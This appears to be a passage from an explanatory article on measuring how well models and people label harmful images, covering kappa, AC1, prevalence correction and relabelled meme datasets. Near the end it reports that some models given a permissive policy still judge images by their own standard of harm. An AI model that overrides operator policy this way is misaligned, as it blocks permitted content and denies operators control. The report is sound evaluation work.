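| Share of items that are harmful | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.7% | 90.8% | 0.72 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 94.7% |
| 34.6% | 93.3% | 0.85 | 90.5% |
| 2.7% | 94.9% | 0.47 | 33.3% |
| 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.14 | 8.3% |

Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 2.7%, a program that called everything harmless would be right 97.3% of the time, more often than this labeller. Halving the labeller's false alarms would raise its precision from 33% to 50%, while catching every harmful item would raise it only to 36%.

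### The kappa paradoxes

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. This is one of two odd properties of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990, and Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate both with tables of 100 items in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two labellers who agree on 40 "yes" items and 45 "no" items have 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.70. If they instead agree on 80 "yes" items and 5 "no" items, agreement is still 85% but kappa is 0.32. If they agree on 90 items, all of them "yes", and each says "no" to 5 items that the other calls "yes", agreement is 90% but kappa is −0.05.

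The other paradox is that kappa can be higher when two labellers differ more in how often they say "yes". In one table, they say "yes" to 60 and 70 of the 100 items, agree on 60 and have a kappa of 0.13. In another, they say "yes" to 60 and 30, also agree on 60 and have a kappa of 0.26. The bigger difference lowers chance agreement, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa. A panel that flags far too many or far too few images can therefore get a higher kappa than one that flags about as many as the experts do, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

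### A flaw or a fair warning

Some statisticians conclude that kappa is the wrong measure when one label is much more common than the other. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trials assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04. The researchers recommend always using AC1 instead, a measure proposed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. AC1 was 0.88 for the same answers.

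AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. If π is the average share of "yes" labels, AC1's term is 2π(1 − π), which is at most 0.5 and gets smaller as one label becomes more common. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that this is the chance of two independent labellers disagreeing, not agreeing. In their example, two labellers each say "yes" to 90% of items and never both say "no" to the same item. They agree on 80% of the items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates, and AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11.

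The clinical trials support their view. One of the three people never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. Since the three disagreed on only nine trials, those two must have chosen it for the same trial just once. The three barely agreed on which trials belonged to the rare category, so a kappa of 0.04 describes their agreement fairly.

AC1 can be badly misleading for harmful images because the category that matters is rare. For the invented labeller, AC1 rises from 0.85 to 0.94 as the harm rate falls from 50% to 2.7%. At the lower rate, a program that called everything harmless would score 0.97, although it would never find any harm and its kappa would be 0. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, the B-statistic, but the same program would also score 0.97 on that.

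Kappa's critics have a point when a sample has almost no examples of the rare label. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had models judge chatbot responses in English and in five translations. One judge, Command-A, labelled whether 300 responses about matters such as finance were refusals. It gave the same answer across languages 99.89% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00. A single differing label among 1,800 would produce these figures. The researchers rightly conclude that the high agreement isn't evidence of reliability, but the alpha of zero isn't evidence of unreliability either, because the responses included almost no refusals on which to test the judge.

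Kappa also can't be compared between samples with very different harm rates. The invented labeller is no worse at a harm rate of 2.7% than at 50%, although its kappa is much lower. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* emphasises how strongly kappa depends on the true prevalence. The descriptions on the Landis and Koch scale, such as "moderate", don't take this into account.

Using the same scale for AC1 as for kappa is also a problem, because AC1 is usually higher. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same ratings. The ModerationBench paper uses kappa for agreement between its human labellers and AC1 for agreement between models, so those figures aren't comparable either.

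### Relevance labels in MME-Safety

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for multimodal models, has a real example of high agreement with a lower kappa. It used GPT-4o to label models' responses and compared those labels with the majority labels of human annotators. Each of the 35 annotators labelled 20 random items. The table shows the yes-or-no questions.

| Does the response ... | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
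|---|---|---|
| use the text of the request? | 99.4% | 0.954 |
| give a reason for refusing? | 93.9% | 0.876 |
| include a refusal? | 93.9% | 0.870 |
| address the request? | 93.3% | 0.630 |
| contain harmful content? | 92.2% | 0.720 |
| use the image? | 88.9% | 0.741 |
| identify the risk? | 88.9% | 0.716 |
| offer a safe alternative? | 88.3% | 0.751 |

GPT-4o agreed with people more often on whether a response addressed the request (relevance) than on whether it offered a safe alternative, but kappa was lower for relevance. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a large majority of the responses being relevant.

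Even with that explanation, the low kappa matters. All the percentages in the table fit a sample of 180 responses. If that was the sample size, GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed on the relevance of 12 responses, and a kappa of 0.630 means that both called another 12 irrelevant. They would then have agreed on only half of the 24 responses that at least one side called irrelevant. Someone using GPT-4o to find irrelevant responses would learn much more from this than from the 93.3% agreement.

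### What to report when harm is rare

The simplest remedy is to publish the full table of counts, with the flagged and cleared items split by their human label. Readers can then calculate accuracy, kappa, precision and recall, and see how many harmful items the figures are based on. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately. For the invented labeller at a harm rate of 2.7%, agreement on "yes", which is the same as the F1 score, is 0.49, and agreement on "no" is 0.97.

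Each harm category also needs its own table, since most categories are rarer than harm as a whole. Suppose self-harm appears in one image in 1,000, and a panel finds 90% of those images and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. About 8% of the images it labels self-harm would actually show self-harm. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also advises checking kappa for each category.

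False alarms can also be spread very unevenly across categories. When Majumdar and colleagues gave ten models examples of past moderation decisions instead of detailed rules, the "rude" category accounted for 43% of false alarms on the random posts. Someone who only wants to filter nudity could ignore those, but would need the figures by category to know that.

The random set has too few harmful examples, since 24 harmful posts across nine categories average fewer than three per category. A group can measure precision efficiently by labelling more of the flagged items. For the invented labeller, labelling 500 flagged items would measure precision to within about four percentage points.

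Recall is harder to measure because it depends on harmful items that the labeller cleared. These make up only 270 of the 92,705 cleared items in the example, so a sample of 500 would contain one or two. The estimated recall would be 100% if the sample contained none and 81% if it contained three. To measure recall for a rare harm, a group has to label a great many cleared images or find another way to search for the harmful ones it missed.

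It also can't use a sample with many harmful items and then adjust the result for a lower harm rate, unless the sample's harmless items are as difficult as those found where harm is rarer. Gemini's error rates on the moderated posts would predict a precision of about 4% on the random posts, but its actual precision there was 55%.

### Correcting the total

Sometimes a group doesn't need every label to be right, because it only wants to know how common harm is. The invented labeller flags 7.3% of items when 2.7% are harmful, so simply counting its flags would give a figure almost three times too high. A formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 corrects this. The flagged share q consists of the harmful items that the labeller catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

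q = recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

where π is the true harm rate and specificity is the share of harmless items that the labeller clears. Solving for π gives

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.073 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.027.

People have to label a sample to estimate recall and specificity. When harm is rare, a small error in specificity greatly changes the estimated harm rate. If the specificity estimate were 96% instead of 95%, the estimated harm rate would be 3.8%. At 94% it would be 1.5%, and at 92% it would be negative. An error of one point in recall would hardly matter. With 500 harmless items, the margin of error for specificity is about two percentage points, so the sample would have to be much larger.

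The correction that Saffari and Pierri used in their TikTok audit gives the same answer if it uses the precision at this harm rate, 33.3% (0.073 × 0.333 / 0.90 = 0.027). Precision changes with the harm rate, so using the 94.7% from the balanced sample would give a harm rate of 7.7%, which is even further from 2.7% than the uncorrected 7.3%.

A random sample from the collection itself avoids the need to carry error rates over from another one. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with the model's labels for everything else. In outline, it works like this:

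estimated harm rate = share the model flags in the whole collection + average of (human label − model label) in the sample,

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the model flags 7.3% of a million images. In a random sample of 2,000 of them, people call 54 harmful and the model flags 146. The average difference is (54 − 146)/2,000 = −4.6 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to 2.7%.

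In this example, however, the human labels alone give an estimate of 54/2,000 = 2.7%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 1.0 point, because the model's many false alarms add noise. A later version of the method fixes this by weighting the model's labels between 0 and 1, according to how closely they follow the human ones. The best weight here is about 0.33, which reduces the margin to 0.6 points, about the same as using human labels alone on 2,800 images instead of 2,000. The gain would be much larger if harmful images were common or the model made fewer mistakes.

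Both corrections treat the human labels as true and correct only the total. In the example with 100,000 items, a group may learn that about 2,700 are harmful, but its dataset still has 7,295 flagged items, and the correction does not show which 4,865 of them are harmless. A filter trained on these labels would learn from the false alarms, and the better estimate would not help a person whose post was wrongly flagged. People could check all 7,295 flagged items and remove the false alarms, but the 270 harmful items that the labeller had cleared would remain in the dataset as harmless. They would make up about one in every 340 unchecked items.

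## Relabelled image sets: when the human reference is itself in doubt

Every check described so far treats the human labels as correct. But several groups have re-examined existing collections of harmful images and changed many of the labels, including more than a third in each of two collections. When a vote contradicts a human label, the vote may be right, or the models and the people may have used different definitions.

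### Reviewing the labels that models dispute

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, built a moderation system in which a multimodal model describes an image in several ways and the descriptions are checked against a written rule. They ran four versions, each with a different multimodal model, on part of Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and on HarMeme's set of memes about COVID-19. Reviewers then looked at every meme for which at least three versions contradicted the existing label.

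| | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Memes tested | 2,000 | 3,544 |
| Label disputed by at least three versions | 489 | 683 |
| Label rejected by reviewers | 356 (73%) | 525 (77%) |
| Changed from harmless to harmful | 293 | 258 |
| Changed from harmful to harmless | 63 | 267 |

The reviewers came from a pool of 80 annotators with expertise in security and content safety. They decided whether each meme broke the rule the system had used, and at least two had to agree. The paper doesn't state whether they could see the old label or the models' answers. If they could, some may have deferred to the models.

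To qualify, annotators had to score at least 80% on a test of images on which the system and the old label agreed. This kept out careless people, but also anyone who often disagreed with the system on those images.

Reviewers who guessed would have rejected about half of the labels, so the models were probably right in many of these disputes. But the reviewers saw only disputed memes, so they could not find mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators. The corrected labels therefore favour the models. On Hateful Memes, a vote of the four versions contradicted 489 of the 2,000 old labels, so it matched at most 76%. After the corrections it contradicts only 133, so it could match up to 93%. The 1,511 undisputed memes could not lower that figure, because nobody checked them. Reviewing a random sample of those memes in the same way would have shown how many wrong labels remained.

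Three of the researchers reviewed the more explicit collections themselves, to spare other people from seeing them. In a set of pornographic images, one version of the system had labelled 82 images normal, and the researchers agreed on 62. The images were frames from pornographic videos, and some frames showed nothing explicit. In a set of bloody images, they agreed with the system's labels on 30 of 43 images. Many of those pictures showed red pigment or horror scenes without real blood.

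### Three causes of a mismatch

Suppose a news photograph shows a man at a protest with a red stain on his shirt. A panel labels it violent and an expert labels it safe.

The expert may have looked at the picture on a small screen and mistaken a wound for paint, though the wound is clear at full size. Or the stain may really be paint, and the panel may be wrong. Checking the picture again, or its original caption, would settle the question either way.

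The expert and the panel may instead have both recognised the wound but followed different policies. The panel's prompt counts any visible injury as violence, while the expert's guidelines prohibit only gratuitous gore. Each label is correct under its own policy, so looking at the picture again won't resolve the disagreement. The group has to choose a definition and relabel the images under it.

They may also use the same definition but disagree about whether this picture is gratuitous. The expert thinks it documents an event, but another expert with the same training might think the close-up is there to shock. Asking more people would show how opinion divides, though not who is right. Whoever is responsible for the policy can decide the case or add a more specific rule, and the dataset can record that people disagreed.

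To find out which cause applies, a group can ask the labellers to look at the disputed images again using one written definition. A labeller who now notices something they missed made a slip. If the labellers had used different definitions and now agree, the policy was the problem. If they still disagree after discussing what the picture shows, they probably have a real difference of opinion, or the definition is too vague.

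The corrections that Bao and colleagues describe seem to have several of these causes. Some of the original annotators apparently made mistakes because they didn't know certain derogatory terms. Policy differed for a collection of protest photographs, where the original violence scores covered only physical violence but the system also flagged aggressive or racist text. Some dataset publishers also told the researchers that standards had changed since the images were collected. The paper doesn't report how many corrections had each cause, so the 356 and 525 rejected labels can't all be counted as annotators' mistakes.

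### One definition for five collections

Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, combined five public collections into MemeMind, a dataset of 43,223 memes, and relabelled everything under a single definition. It has five kinds of harm: discrimination, offensive content, violence, vulgarity and "antagonism", which means content that tries to provoke social conflict. The share of labels that changed varied enormously:

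| Original collection | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| HarMeme | 36.5% |
| Hateful Memes | 36.2% |
| MAMI | 25.3% |
| MET | 7.5% |
| ToxiCN-MM | 2.3% |

Gu and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the definitions used by the original collections. This is plausible, because a crude sexual joke that attacks nobody could be labelled harmless in a collection about hate and harmful in MemeMind. But the paper doesn't separate labels that changed because the definition changed from labels that were corrected mistakes, or report how many labels changed in each direction.

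A panel that followed MemeMind's definition perfectly would match only about 64% of the original Hateful Memes labels. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that the panel performed poorly.

Models also helped to write the new labels. GPT-4o wrote a first analysis of each meme, and two other models checked it. All three agreed on 88.6% of the memes, but experts who reviewed those memes corrected errors in 16% of them. Some of these corrections may have changed only the written reasoning, not the label. The experts labelled the remaining 11.4% from scratch. In a separate blind test on 1,000 memes, five trained annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, so people could apply the new definition consistently.

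The published examples of corrections include one that fixes a clear mistake by the models and one that is debatable. The models labelled a meme about the founding of the Republican Party in 1854 as harmful, although it only stated historical facts. They labelled as harmless a meme in which Julian Assange complains that he is called a criminal for giving away information about governments and companies, while Mark Zuckerberg is celebrated for selling people's private information. The experts changed this label to harmful because they found the meme politically charged and antagonistic. But MemeMind's definition of antagonism excludes legitimate dissent, and many people would consider this meme legitimate dissent.

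### Relabelling images to fit a new policy

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that checks images for sexually explicit material, dangerous content and gore. To test it, Google's researchers selected 603 images close to their own categories from UnsafeBench, an existing collection with 11 categories of harm. They relabelled the images because their policy differed from the one used for the original labels.

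Their narrow policy prohibits graphic sexual acts but not every sexual image, and violence only if it is shocking, sensational or gratuitous. To count as dangerous, an image has to facilitate or encourage real-world harm, so one that merely shows something illegal may be allowed. After the relabelling, so few dangerous and violent images remained that the researchers replaced F1 scores for those two categories with the share of harmless images that each filter cleared. In the paper, they don't specify whether people or a model assigned the new labels.

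The researchers also tested LlavaGuard, another group's filter, once with its own policy in the prompt and once with Google's. With its own policy, it cleared 13% of the images that were free of violence according to Google's labels. With Google's policy, it cleared 40%. For dangerous content, the share rose from 27% to 69%. The rest of the prompt was also worded differently, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. Still, many of the filter's apparent false alarms arose because the researchers asked it to apply one policy and scored it against another.

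### What guidelines do to human judgements

People also flag different images when their instructions change. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label the same set of images under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. The strictest policy banned any physical intimacy, so a picture of a couple embracing counted as unsafe. The two extreme policies were deliberately unusual, so the differences between real platforms are probably smaller.

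Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied the reasons people give for their judgements. They recruited 637 people of varied ethnicity, age and gender to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, and analysed the raters' 5,372 comments. According to the abstract, guidelines influence which images annotators flag, but all the raters had the same guidelines, so the study can't show how different ones would have changed what they flagged.

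Each person in the study rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. Every group gave higher ratings for others, but the gap varied. White annotators averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black annotators averaged 1.09 and 1.23. Annotators who are asked only whether an image "is harmful" have to choose between these questions themselves, and their choice affects the label.

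Annotators also considered things that the harm categories left out. Some took a face distorted by the image generator as a sign of pain. A language model classified about 24% of the comments as expressing a moral view, but found no moral language in the instructions. The model missed many moral statements in an earlier test, so the real share may be higher.

For one image, whose prompt involved a racial slur, all the Black annotators chose "safe" and all the others chose "unsafe". Such a clean split is unlikely to come from labelling mistakes. Black annotators were one of five ethnic groups in the study, so a majority vote would presumably have labelled the image unsafe without recording their disagreement.

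### Keeping the spread of answers

One proposal is to keep every person's answers and score models against the full distribution of answers. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tried this on 300 videos about a German state election, all removed by TikTok. People answered five questions about each video. They agreed well on whether it was political (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48).

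For questions with an alpha of at least 0.667, the researchers used the majority answer as usual. For the others, they ran each model five times and compared the share of runs that answered yes with the share of people who did. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average over all videos of

(share of model runs − share of people)².

If three of five people and all five runs call a video intolerant, the video scores (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If only three of the five runs do, it scores 0. A group with a panel of judges could use the share of judges instead of the share of runs.

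On intolerance, larger models did worse than medium-sized ones. Gemma 3 scored 0.31 with 27 billion parameters and 0.17 with 12 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.20 with 72 billion and 0.12 with 7 billion. The largest Gemma model did worse than a program that ignores the video and always answers "50%", which could score no worse than 0.25 by the formula above. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident, so that all five runs give the same answer even when people are divided.

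The spread of annotators' answers also has problems as a reference. If one of five annotators clicks the wrong button, the result looks the same as a minority opinion. If annotators understood the definition differently, the share choosing each label mixes answers to different questions. A model's repeated runs also differ because of random word choice, which has little to do with why people disagree, so the model's shares can match the annotators' by accident.

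There is also the practical objection that a platform must either remove a picture or leave it up, even when annotators disagree. Users can reasonably expect it to apply a published rule the same way to everyone, and most benchmarks need a single correct answer. Wang, Díaz and colleagues accept this, and write that evaluations based on a policy serve "essential regulatory and design purposes". They want annotators' comments and disagreements to supplement these evaluations.

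A dataset can meet both needs by storing each person's answer and the policy they used. If four of ten people call a meme hateful under that policy, a general platform that follows the majority would leave it up, while a children's service might remove anything that three or more people object to. Each gets a single decision from the same data. Storing answers costs almost nothing, but collecting ten per image is expensive, so a group might collect that many only for categories where people often disagree.

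### Rules that a labeller can check

A rule that labellers can check against the picture leaves them less room to disagree than a vague one. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this with the rule-based judge described at the start, using two versions of a rule about people in swimwear or underwear. The judge was 74% accurate when the rule prohibited legs spread "in a suggestive way" and 98% accurate when it prohibited legs spread at an angle of more than 90 degrees. Each version was tested on only 100 images, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

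They also tested a set of 14 rules on about 1,400 images, half of which broke a rule. When they asked InternVL2-76B only whether an image was inappropriate for public viewing, it matched 71.8% of the labels. With all the rules in the prompt, it matched 85.5%. The group's full method, which also corrects for the model's biases, reached 94.8%. Part of the first improvement comes from giving the model the same rules the labels were based on, instead of relying on a general idea of what is appropriate.

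These results show that the judge can apply the rules, but not that the rules pick out the right images. The researchers used an image generator to make the test images from prompts describing violations and near-violations, and discarded images that didn't match their prompts. No independent group of people decided whether the images were harmful.

Some of the rules cover too much. One prohibits pictures of two people lying on a bed and touching, which would include a mother with a sleeping baby. Another prohibits pictures of anyone taking a shower or bath, which would include many soap advertisements. The 90-degree rule would block a synchronised swimmer and allow a sexual pose at 80 degrees. Checkable rules make labels more consistent, but can make them less valid if the aim was to block sexual images.

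*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the facts about an image from the policy. Three models vote on facts, such as whether the picture shows nudity and whether the setting is medical. A program then applies the policy's rules to those facts. A medical site's policy might allow nudity in a medical setting, while a family site's policy might block it everywhere. When the policy changes, the group reruns the program without a new vote. In the benchmark, 262 of the 265 images are allowed under some combinations of policies and blocked under others.

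The three models were unanimous on 97.5% of the facts. But there were about 53 facts per image, so the models disagreed on more than one per image on average, and a single wrong fact can change the final label. Some of the facts also require judgement, such as whether a picture is sexually suggestive, so people can reasonably disagree about them. People who labelled a sample without seeing the answers matched 88% of the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other. In a separate quality check, 95% of the items passed.

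Existing models often failed to change their verdict when the policy changed. Song and colleagues tested them on pairs that combined the same image with two policies, one that allowed it and one that blocked it. Gemini 3 Flash got both answers right for 51% of the pairs, GPT-5.4 for 46% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 19%. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always giving the same answer would score zero. Newer models may do better, but a model can evidently be given a policy and still judge images largely by its own standard of harm. A group that edits its policy and reruns its panel should therefore check that the votes change on some images whose labels ought to change.
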